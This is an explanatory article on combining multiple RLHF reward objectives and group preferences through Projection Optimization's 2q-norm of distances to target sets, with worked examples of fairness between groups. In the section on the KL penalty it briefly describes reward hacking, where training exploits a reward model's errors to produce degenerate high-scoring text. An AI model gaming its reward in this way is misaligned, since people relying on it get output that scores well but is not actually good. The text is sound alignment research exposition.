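# Combining human reward objectives by 2q-norm distance to target sets, and how the exponent affects fairness between groups

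## Several rewards, several groups, one model

Developers of large language models train them partly on human judgments of their answers, so that they produce answers people prefer. People want several things from an answer, such as helpfulness, safety or humour, and they disagree about how much each one matters. Training optimises a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine several scores and the demands of several groups. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) proposes a rule for this. Each group states which results it would accept, and the method measures how far the model falls short of each group's demand. Training then minimises a weighted combination of these shortfalls, a 2q-norm, in which the exponent q sets how strongly large shortfalls outweigh small ones.

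The rule belongs to pluralistic alignment, a field that treats human disagreement as part of what a model should be trained for. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and distinguished three aims. A model can present the range of views that people hold on a question (Overton pluralism), follow a perspective that someone specifies (steerable pluralism), or give answers in the same proportions as some population (distributional pluralism). Each aim also needs a stated reference, which can be a whole population, a country or a subgroup. The 2q-norm rule pursues none of these aims directly, since it produces one compromise model for everybody. Wu and Bodhwani treat goals such as raising the welfare of the worst-off group as valuable but distinct, because reaching them need not preserve the spread of opinion.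 *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes two projects at Singh's research institute that take other approaches. One keeps a portfolio of models, and the other learns a distribution of reward functions.

### From comparisons to a reward

Xiong and Singh build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as the main way to align large language models. RLHF uses comparisons because people struggle to give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. Developers first fine-tune a model on a small set of good example answers. The model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score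 any response to a given prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses, and r for the reward. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A response has a 50% probability of being chosen over another with equal reward, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons alone don't fix the scale's zero point. Methods that set targets need a fixed zero, because without one a target such as "at least 0.5 on harmlessness" has no meaning. In their theory, Xiong and Singh fix the scale by assuming a known baseline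 model that earns a known average reward on every objective.

In the last stage, training changes the model so that its responses earn more reward. Researchers call the model a policy at this point, written π: a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. Rawat explains that without the penalty, training exploits the reward model's errors and produces degenerate text with high scores, a failure known as reward hacking. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability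 by exp(r/β) and rescales, so at β = 1 a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000.

When annotators disagree, this procedure already combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. With unlimited comparisons and a reward free to take any value, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the probability that a random annotator prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. If most annotators prioritise helpfulness and a minority prioritises harmlessness, the trained model also inherits that imbalance (*MGDA-Decoupled*, 2026).

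### Separate objectives, shared scores

One remedy is to ask people about one quality at a time. Xiong and Singh give the example of two research papers, which readers find easier to compare on novelty, clarity or correctness than overall. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. Its crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a worker who must pick one overall winner has to decide which quality matters more. With separate questions, workers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% for a single overall preference. This gain of five to seven points is modest and comes from one project, and roughly a third of the judgments still conflicted.

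Separate questions also reveal conflicts between objectives. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons to predict people's choices did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

Suppose there are m objectives, each with its own reward function, and N groups of people. Xiong and Singh assume that the reward functions are the same for everyone and that groups differ in how they use them. Two groups can agree that a response scores 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness but disagree about whether it is good. A group's objective weights, α, are nonnegative numbers that sum to one and represent how much the group cares about each objective.

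*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100. Nearly everyone wanted helpfulness (mean 89.6, standard deviation 14.3), but opinions about safety varied much more (mean 80.5, standard deviation 25.1). These stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features of a text people went on to reward. Participants differed stably in the weight they gave to features such as length, but they had a median of six conversations each, so the study could estimate individual weights only poorly. Pooling people into groups gives more data per estimate, but this helps only if the members of a group have the same weights.

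Because the groups share the same scores, a group under Xiong and Singh's weights can be indifferent to humour but cannot want less of it, unless the developer adds seriousness as a separate objective. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) instead allows negative personal weights, so one user can reward exactly what another penalises.

### The reward vector and Pareto optimality

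With several objectives, a policy's performance is a list of numbers. The reward vector S(π) has one entry per objective:

Sᵢ(π) = expected reward on objective i − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Every entry of the reward vector includes the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each entry is an expectation over prompts and responses, so different distributions of scores can give the same vector. Ignoring the penalty, a policy whose answers score (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half has the reward vector (0.5, 0.5), as does a policy whose answers all score (0.5, 0.5).

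A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. For example, suppose the available policies have (helpfulness, harmlessness) vectors of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.5). The policy at (0.4, 0.5) is not Pareto optimal, because the one at (0.5, 0.5) is more helpful and equally harmless. Moving between any two of the other three improves one objective but worsens the other, so all three are Pareto optimal and together form the Pareto front. Pareto optimality does not determine which of these trade-offs to choose, and even a very safe but nearly useless model can be Pareto optimal.

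### The weighted sum and the complaint against it

Most methods choose a trade by fixing the weights in advance and adding up:

r(x, y) = α₁r₁(x, y) + … + αₘrₘ(x, y)

The model is then trained on this sum as an ordinary reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that each weight sets how much one unit of an objective adds to the total. A large enough gain on one objective can therefore offset any loss on another. With equal weights, the vectors (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) all score 0.5. A policy at (0.1, 0.95) scores higher, at 0.525, although its helpfulness is only 0.1.

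Groups can lose out in the same way. Suppose 80% of people put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, and the other 20% do the opposite. Averaging by population gives helpfulness a weight of 0.74. With the averaged weights, a policy that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness gets a total of about 0.64, which beats the 0.5 for a balanced policy that scores 0.5 on both. With the minority's own weights, the winning policy gets only 0.26, while the balanced policy still gets 0.5.

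Experiments have produced sacrifices of this kind. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on a harm score, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, pushed one quality too far to the detriment of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than a method that adjusted the balance during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine existing ways of combining objectives while training small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only linear weighting made an objective worse. That counts against the weighted sum, but the eight methods that reduced accuracy on the first model included a non-linear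 rule, so changing the formula does not by itself protect the weak objective.

Critics also raise a geometric objection to fixed weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that they can reach only the parts of the Pareto front that bulge outward. For example, if the only policies scored (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two rewards, all three would be Pareto optimal. Yet no weights would select the balanced policy, because one of the extremes always has a weighted average of at least 0.5. The objection weakens if policies can act at random, as language models do. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums can then form the whole front. In the example, following each extreme policy half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better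 than (0.45, 0.45) on both rewards.

With the KL penalty, some linear weights lead in principle to a balanced policy, although a developer would have to know them before training begins. Xiong and Singh's claim in their abstract that linear aggregation rules out policies that favour the worst objective is therefore too strong for randomised policies.

### The power mean

A power mean builds the concern for balance into the formula. For non-negative scores z₁ to zₘ, raise each score to the power p, take the weighted average, and undo the power:

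power mean = (α₁z₁^p + … + αₘzₘ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The formula is undefined at p = 0, where its limit, the weighted geometric mean, replaces it. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Xiong and Singh borrow this family from social choice theory, where it follows from a short list of axioms. The table shows its values for three reward vectors with equal weights.

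| Within-group exponent p | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

For (0.2, 0.8) at p = 0.5, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.894, their average is 0.671, and squaring that gives a score of 0.45. The balanced vector has the same score at every p. The most lopsided vector scores highest at p = 1 and lowest at every smaller p in the table.

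### The 2q-norm score

Nuoya Xiong and Aarti Singh of Carnegie Mellon University released their method in a preprint dated 25 February 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The idea of steering a vector toward a set goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell's theory of approachability, which Xiong and Singh adopted from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The method remains a research proposal. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), widely deployed RLHF systems do not run approachability algorithms.

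In this method each group supplies its objective weights, its exponent p and a threshold c. The group's target set contains every reward vector whose power mean, by the group's own weights and exponent, is at least c. The score takes each group's distance from its target set, raises it to the power 2q, averages the results using the group weights, and takes the 2q-th root:

D_q(π) = ( Σₙ ζₙ · d(S(π), Wₙ)^(2q) )^(1/(2q))

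Training seeks the policy with the lowest score.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S(π) | reward vector | the policy's expected reward on each objective, less the KL penalty |
| Wₙ | target set | the reward vectors that group n accepts |
| d(S(π), Wₙ) | shortfall | the straight-line distance from the reward vector to the target set, zero once the policy meets the target |
| ζₙ | group weight | the share of influence given to group n, such as its population share; the shares sum to one |
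| q | between-group exponent | a number of at least 1 that sets how strongly large shortfalls dominate |

Xiong and Singh describe the task as minimising malfare, the counterpart of welfare, which aggregates losses across groups. They first write it with squared distances and an exponent q, which gives exactly the square of D_q, so the same policy minimises both. The 2 in 2q comes from this squaring, which also makes the score at q = 1 the root mean square of the shortfalls, not their plain average. Lowering p makes the judgment across objectives within a group more egalitarian, while raising q does the same between groups.

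## The target set that states what a group finds acceptable

Xiong and Singh define a group's target set, the reward vectors that it accepts, as

W = { z : every zᵢ ≥ 0 and (α₁z₁^p + … + αₘzₘ^p)^(1/p) ≥ c }

Here z is a list of m rewards, one per objective. The weights α and the exponent p determine how the group trades one objective against another, and the threshold c determines how much it demands overall. The group's shortfall is the distance from z to the nearest point of the target set W. This distance is zero inside W, so further improvement there does not reduce it.

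### Threshold and weights

The power mean of equal scores is that same score, whatever the weights and exponent. A threshold of 0.42 therefore means that the group accepts a model scoring 0.42 on every objective, along with any uneven mix of scores for which the group's power mean is at least 0.42. Cousins (2021) points out in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that a power mean also keeps the units of its inputs, so the threshold c is measured in reward points. Doubling c doubles the distance of every boundary point from the origin.

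The choice of threshold also has to account for the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because S(π) subtracts that penalty from every entry of the reward vector. With β = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 2, the penalty is 0.2, so a model needs an expected reward of 0.62 on every objective for every entry to reach 0.42.

The weights matter most at p = 1. Suppose a model scores 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. A group with weights of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness gives it an average of 0.74, and a group with the opposite weights gives it 0.26. With c = 0.42, only the first group accepts the model. As p falls, the first group's rating falls to 0.70 at p = 0, 0.32 at p = −5 and 0.22 at p = −20. At minus infinity, both groups rate the model at 0.20, its lower score, whatever their weights.

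An objective with zero weight has no effect at any finite p, but a minimum taken over all objectives would still include it. Cousins avoids this jump by requiring every weight to be positive. Shapira and colleagues report that a logistic model can learn the weights from people's choices of which objective to compare responses on.

### How the exponent shapes the set

With two objectives, the boundary of the target set is a line or curve on a graph of helpfulness against harmlessness. The table shows whether the vector (0.2, 0.8) falls within each set, using equal weights and c = 0.42.

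| Exponent p | Boundary of the set | Lowest helpfulness accepted when harmlessness is 0.8 | Verdict on (0.2, 0.8) | Distance from (0.2, 0.8) to the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight line | 0.04 | acceptable | 0 |
| 0.5 | curve that meets the axes at 1.68 | 0.16 | acceptable | 0 |
| 0 | curve that never meets the axes | 0.22 | unacceptable | 0.02 |
| −1 | curve that levels off at 0.21 | 0.28 | unacceptable | 0.08 |
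| minus infinity | right-angled corner at (0.42, 0.42) | 0.42 | unacceptable | 0.22 |

All five boundaries pass through (0.42, 0.42). They separate away from that point because the power mean of unequal scores falls as p falls. Each set in the table therefore lies inside the one above it, so lowering p never makes a group easier to satisfy.

At p = 1 the boundary is the edge of a half-space, which is a straight line for two objectives and a flat surface for more, and the weights set its tilt. Each point lost on helpfulness must be made up by a fixed amount of harmlessness, so the group would accept a helpfulness of zero if harmlessness reached 0.84. At p = 0.5 it would accept zero only if harmlessness reached 1.68, which may be unattainable.

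At p = 0, which gives the geometric mean, no harmlessness score can make up for a helpfulness score of zero, but a very high score can make up for a very low one that is above zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to optimise molecules, uses the geometric mean as one way to combine rewards.

A negative exponent p gives each objective i a floor of c · αᵢ^(1/|p|), where αᵢ is the objective's weight. At p = −1, the floor is 0.21 for an objective with a weight of 0.5, but only 0.04 for one with a weight of 0.1. At p = −5, the floor for the lower-weight objective rises to 0.27. At p = −∞, every floor equals c.

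### Why p cannot exceed 1

Cousins shows that the power mean is concave for every p up to 1, so if two reward vectors both reach the threshold, every mixture of them does too. W is therefore convex, so each vector outside W has exactly one nearest point inside. If two points of W tied for nearest, the point halfway between them would also be in W and would be closer than either.

When p is above 1, the target set is no longer guaranteed to be convex. At p = 2, with equal weights and c = 0.42, the vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) both pass with a power mean of 0.424, but their equal mixture (0.3, 0.3) has a power mean of 0.3 and fails. A model at (0, 0) would be equally near to every point on a quarter circle, and some of those points lie toward more helpfulness while others lie toward more harmlessness. Training needs a single direction of improvement, which the nearest point provides when p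 is at most 1.

### Measuring the shortfall

The distance has a simple formula at each end of the range. At p = 1, for non-negative rewards,

d(z, W) = max(0, c − (α₁z₁ + … + αₘzₘ)) / √(α₁² + … + αₘ²)

With equal weights and c = 0.42 again, the vector (0.2, 0.3) has an average of 0.25, which is 0.17 too low. Dividing this shortfall by √0.5 gives a distance of 0.240. The nearest acceptable vector is (0.37, 0.47), which raises both rewards by 0.17.

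At minus infinity the distance depends only on the objectives that fall below the threshold:

d(z, W) = √( max(0, c − z₁)² + … + max(0, c − zₘ)² )

For the same vector, the gaps are 0.22 and 0.12, which give a distance of 0.251. The nearest acceptable vector is now (0.42, 0.42), so the lower reward has to rise almost twice as much as the higher one. For exponents in between, a numerical solver usually has to find the nearest acceptable vector.

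The first formula also shows that the method includes the ordinary weighted sum as a special case. If no model can reach a weighted average above c, the maximum in the formula never cuts off a surplus. The distance is then a constant minus the weighted average, divided by another constant, so the policy with the smallest distance has the largest weighted sum. For instance, with equal weights and c = 0.6, the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.95) lie at distances of 0.141 and 0.106, so the second, more unequal policy is preferred, as it is under a weighted sum. With c = 0.42, both distances are zero and the policies tie.

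### Distance compared with the power mean

A more direct goal would be to maximise the power mean itself. Minimising Xiong and Singh's distance selects the same policies when c equals c*, the highest power mean that any available policy reaches. At least one policy then lies in the target set, and because no policy can exceed c*, the policies at distance zero are exactly those that maximise the power mean.

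If c is lower than c*, every policy that meets the threshold has a distance of zero, including the best one. If c is higher than c*, no policy meets the threshold, and the policy nearest to the target set may not have the highest power mean. The exception is p = 1, where the formula above ranks policies by their weighted average however high c is.

The effect of setting a threshold too high is easiest to see when the exponent is minus infinity, because the aim is then to protect the worst objective. Suppose a model can reach any non-negative rewards for which twice its helpfulness plus its harmlessness is at most 1.5. When this total is 1.5, gaining one point of helpfulness means losing two points of harmlessness. The highest attainable minimum is 0.5, when both rewards equal 0.5.

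| Threshold c | Nearest policy (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reward on the worst objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | (0.44, 0.62) | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | (0.30, 0.90) | 0.30 |
| 3 | (0.00, 1.50) | 0.00 |

Raising the required level c for both objectives lowers the reward on the worst one until it reaches zero. When every reward zᵢ is below c, the squared distance is the sum of the terms (c − zᵢ)². For two objectives this expands to 2c² − 2c(z₁ + z₂) + z₁² + z₂². The first term is the same for every policy, and when c is very large the second outweighs the rest, so the method maximises the sum of the rewards. A group that asks for far too much therefore loses the protection its exponent was meant to provide.

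### What a misjudged threshold costs

Nobody knows c* before training, so any chosen threshold will be somewhat wrong. Theorem 3.3 in Xiong and Singh's paper limits the damage at minus infinity. Let π be the policy nearest to the target set for a threshold c. Then

worst reward under π ≥ c* − (√m + 1) · |c − c*|

With m objectives, the reward on the worst objective falls short of the best possible value by at most (√m + 1) times the error in c. This factor is about 2.4 for two objectives and 4.2 for ten.

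The proof compares π with an ideal policy π*, whose worst reward is c*.

1. Under π*, every reward is at least c*, so it falls below c by at most |c − c*|. Combining m such gaps gives a distance of at most √m · |c − c*|.
2. The policy π minimises the distance, so its distance is no larger than that of π*.
3. The gap on one objective cannot exceed the distance as a whole. The worst reward under π is therefore at least c − √m · |c − c*|.
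4. Since c is itself at least c* − |c − c*|, substituting this into step 3 gives the result.

Treating the two kinds of error separately gives tighter limits from the same steps. If c is too low, π* and π both have a distance of zero, so the worst reward is at least c and the loss is at most the error. If c is too high, c equals c* plus the error, and step 3 gives a loss of at most (√m − 1) times the error. In the example with c = 0.8, the theorem as stated guarantees only that the worst reward is at least −0.22, while the tighter version guarantees at least 0.38. The actual worst reward was 0.44.

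For two objectives, the guaranteed limit on the loss per point of error is thus smaller when c is too high (0.41) than when it is too low (1). With five or more objectives, the limit is smaller when c is too low. All these limits assume that training finds the policy with the smallest distance. If training stops at a policy with a larger distance, the guarantee weakens by the difference.

### The missing zero

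The definition of W allows only non-negative rewards, because fractional powers, logarithms and most of power-mean theory do not work for negative numbers. Comparisons of responses do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so rewards are known only up to an added constant. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Averaged over prompts, these constants shift every policy's expected reward by the same unknown amount.

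Their remedy is to choose a fixed calibration policy and require its average reward to be zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures value relative to such a policy. Xiong and Singh's baseline model plays the same role. If its average reward on each objective is zero, a negative entry means that a model does worse than the baseline after the drift penalty, and the threshold c is the improvement over the baseline that the group demands.

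This device fixes one constant per objective, which is enough when people judge each objective separately. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which people compare whole outcomes and may declare two of them incomparable. The data then leave more than a shift undetermined.

The choice of zero on the reward scale can change which policy ranks higher. At p = 0 with equal weights, the power mean is 0.40 for (0.2, 0.8) and 0.45 for (0.45, 0.45), so the balanced policy ranks higher. Adding one point to every reward changes the means to 1.47 and 1.45, and the unbalanced policy then ranks higher. Raising the threshold by the same amount does not correct for this, since (0.2, 0.8) fails a threshold of 0.42 but (1.2, 1.8) passes a threshold of 1.42. As the added constant grows, the power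 mean approaches an ordinary average, and a low p gives the weaker objective less protection.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, face the same difficulty in combining the rewards of several parties. They add a constant large enough to make every value positive, but acknowledge that different constants may lead to different best policies. Comparing the minimum reward with a threshold is safer in this respect, because the result does not change if every reward and the threshold shift by the same amount.

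Negative rewards also occur in practice. One of the average rewards in Xiong and Singh's experiments is below zero, and a baseline method in their comparison clips rewards at zero. The distance works better than the power mean for negative rewards, since even a vector with negative entries has a nearest point in W. For example, when the power-mean exponent is minus infinity and c = 0.42, (−0.3, 0.9) has a shortfall of 0.72.

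At p = 1, however, the non-negativity condition also excludes any vector with a negative entry, which a threshold on the weighted average does not. The vector (−0.3, 1.2) has an average of 0.45, above the threshold of 0.42, but it lies 0.3 outside the target set because its first entry is negative. A developer who expects p = 1 to behave like a weighted sum could miss this. Which vectors the condition excludes also depends on where zero was set on the reward scale.

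### Rewards in different units

Fixing the zero of a reward scale does not fix the size of its unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit reflects how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If annotators often disagree about humour, the humour rewards will lie close together even if humour matters a great deal to everyone. Separately trained reward models also differ in their data and design. Xiong and Singh set c to 0.5 for some pairs of objectives and 1.3 for others.

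Rule-based rewards can differ even more. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools, rewarding correct format from 0 to 1 and correct calls from −3 to 3. The same threshold of 0.5 on both would require a score halfway up the range for format but more than halfway up for calls.

Units affect the distance as well as the set. For the reward vector (0.2, 0.8) at p = 0 with c = 0.42, the nearest acceptable vector raises helpfulness by 0.019 and harmlessness by 0.005, so most of the pressure falls on helpfulness, the weaker objective. If all helpfulness rewards are multiplied by ten and the threshold is adjusted to match, to 1.33, the group accepts the same policies as before. But the nearest acceptable vector now raises harmlessness by 0.07 and helpfulness by only 0.003 in the old units, so most of the pressure falls on the objective that was already doing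 well.

Developers use several kinds of normalisation to put rewards on a common scale, and they suit a target set to different degrees:

- *Rescaling by a known range.* Each reward runs from 0 to 1, which also removes negative values. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the range has to be known in advance. Its own method instead scores each response against others in the same batch, and switching to the fixed range gave similar trade-off curves on two pairs of objectives. That test did not involve a threshold on the rewards.
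- *Rescaling within a set of candidates.* *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks collections of items, gives the best candidate for each request a score of about 1 and the worst a small positive floor. The floor stops one low score from reducing the geometric mean to zero.
- *Standardising within a batch.* *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) subtracts each reward's batch average and divides by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates through its scale alone.
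- *Standardising against a fixed reference.* *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes the average and standard deviation once and keeps them, because batch statistics fluctuate as the model changes early in training.

A target set needs a fixed scale. If scores depend on the other responses in a batch, a model can improve uniformly and still receive the same scores, and a threshold of 0.42 no longer corresponds to a particular level of quality. Scaling scores by a known range or against a fixed reference avoids this, though standardised scores still need a shift to make them non-negative.

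Separate thresholds for each objective would avoid the need for a common c. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward its own threshold, penalises values below it more steeply and gives diminishing weight to gains above it. This transformation applies to each response, whereas W constrains only a model's averages, so a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer can still satisfy it.

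They tested the idea by transforming the harmlessness reward of a small model, Gemma 2B. Excluding ties, an automated judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. The best threshold in their search was zero, the same value as in the untransformed reward, so the gain came from the changed slopes on either side of the threshold. It is therefore little evidence of how well a developer can choose the threshold.

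## How the exponent q combines the groups' shortfalls

When there are several groups, bringing one closer to its target often moves another further away, and q determines how the score weighs their shortfalls against each other. A policy that meets every target scores zero at any q, so the exponent matters only when no available policy can meet them all.

### From squared distances to the 2q-norm

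Xiong and Singh define the harm to group n as the square of its shortfall dₙ, so hₙ = dₙ², and combine the harms with a power mean:

M_q = (ζ₁h₁^q + … + ζ_N h_N^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1

Substituting dₙ² for hₙ and taking the square root, which converts squared reward points back into reward points, gives the 2q-norm score:

D_q = √M_q = (ζ₁d₁^(2q) + … + ζ_N d_N^(2q))^(1/(2q))

The table shows the scores of two policies for two groups of equal weight. The first policy leaves one group 0.2 short and the other 0.6 short, and the second leaves both groups 0.45 short. Lower scores are better.

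| Rule | Power applied to the distances | Score of (0.2, 0.6) | Score of (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| q = 1 | 2 | 0.447 | 0.450 |
| q = 2 | 4 | 0.506 | 0.450 |
| q = 3 | 6 | 0.535 | 0.450 |
| q to infinity | infinity | 0.600 | 0.450 |

At q = 1, which gives the root mean square, the unequal policy still scores slightly better. From q = 2 onward, the equal policy scores better, although its average shortfall is higher.

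The plain average would need 2q = 1, or q = 0.5, but the axioms for aggregating harms require q to be at least 1. This limit applies to the exponent on the harms, however harm is defined. Xiong and Singh define harm as the squared distance. If they had used the distance itself, the same axioms would have allowed the plain average. Squaring also makes training smoother, because the slope of a squared distance shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target, while the slope of a plain distance stays at one up to the boundary and then drops abruptly.

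To see what happens as q grows, take the largest shortfall, d_max, out of the sum:

D_q = d_max · (ζ₁(d₁/d_max)^(2q) + … + ζ_N(d_N/d_max)^(2q))^(1/(2q))

As q rises, the 2q-th power of every ratio below one approaches zero. Only the groups at the maximum have a ratio of one, so the sum approaches their combined weight. The 2q-th root of any positive weight approaches one, which leaves d_max. The group weights therefore have no effect in the limit, and a group with 1% of the weight counts as much as one with 99%.

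*Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) gives an identity that explains why protection calls for a high q but a low p. Minimising a norm of the reciprocals 1/z with exponent s selects the same option as maximising a power mean of the values z with exponent −s, so a high exponent on a quantity being minimised corresponds to a low exponent on one being maximised.

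### Who counts as worst off

In this method, the worst-off group is the one farthest from its own target, which may not be the one with the lowest reward. Suppose group A cares only about helpfulness and has a target of at least 0.9, while group B cares only about harmlessness and has a target of at least 0.4. If the model scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the shortfalls are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. A high q directs training toward helpfulness, even though B has the lower reward. Maximising the lowest reward would instead improve harmlessness first.

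If B had demanded 0.7, its shortfall would be 0.4 and B would be the worst-off group, with no change in how the model behaves. Groups therefore have a reason to inflate their targets.

### How hard each group pulls

The derivative of the sum inside D_q shows how much each group influences training. With respect to the shortfall of group n it is

2q · ζₙ · dₙ^(2q−1)

The factor 2q is the same for every group, so each group's pull is proportional to ζₙ · dₙ^(2q−1). Xiong and Singh base their training updates on this product. Each group pulls the reward vector toward the nearest point of its own target set, and a group that has reached its target exerts no pull.

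The next table compares two groups of equal weight and shows how many times as hard the more distant one pulls.

| Rule | 10% farther away | Twice as far | Three times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| q = 2 | 1.33 | 8 | 27 |
| q = 3 | 1.61 | 32 | 243 |

Under the plain average, a group's pull is just its weight, however badly the model serves it, so a majority always pulls harder than a minority. Under the 2q-norm, pull also grows with distance from the target, so a minority that is far enough away can pull as hard as a majority. To pull as hard as a group with a weight of 0.9, a group with a weight of 0.1 must be 9 times as far from its target at q = 1, 2.08 times at q = 2 and 1.55 times at q = 3.

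### Example 1: a majority and a minority

Consider two objectives on which every point gained on one costs a point on the other, so that the reachable reward vectors are (x, 1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. Group A has a weight of 0.9 and wants the first reward to be 1. Group B has a weight of 0.1 and wants the second reward to be 1. The shortfalls are 1 − x for A and x for B, and training minimises

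0.9(1 − x)^(2q) + 0.1x^(2q)

At the minimum the two pulls balance:

0.9(1 − x)^(2q−1) = 0.1x^(2q−1), so x / (1 − x) = 9^(1/(2q−1))

At q = 1, B's shortfall is nine times A's, so x = 0.9. At q = 2, it is about 2.08 times A's (the cube root of 9), so x is about 0.675.

| Rule | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Average over all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| q = 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.18 |
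| q = 2 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.36 |
| q = 3 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| q = 10 | 0.471 | 0.529 | 0.48 |
| q to infinity | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the weights are population shares. With the plain average, the majority gets all the reward. At q = 1, each group's reward equals its share of the population, so B gets 0.1. Higher values of q move the split toward equality between the groups, and by q = 2 it has moved more than half of the way there.

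The two groups' shortfalls always add up to 1, so raising q doesn't change their total. But the average shortfall per person rises from 0.18 at q = 1 to 0.50 in the limit, because nine people lose for each one who gains. In the limit, a tenth of the population has as much influence on the outcome as the other nine tenths. Whether that is fairer depends on whether equal treatment is owed to the groups or to the people in them.

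Smaller minorities need a higher exponent to reach the same shortfall. If B's weight is 0.01, its shortfall is 0.99 at q = 1, 0.82 at q = 2 and 0.71 at q = 3. Reducing B's shortfall to 0.6 requires a q of about 3.2 when its weight is 0.1 and about 6.2 when its weight is 0.01.

### Example 2: a group that is costly to help

Now let both groups have a weight of 0.5 and keep the same targets, but let the reachable vectors be (x, (1 − x)/3). Giving B one more point of reward costs A three. A's shortfall is still 1 − x, while B's is 1 − (1 − x)/3. At the minimum,

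B's shortfall / A's shortfall = 3^(1/(2q−1))

| Rule | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| q = 1 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 1.20 |
| q = 2 | 0.563 | 0.812 | 1.38 |
| q = 3 | 0.633 | 0.789 | 1.42 |
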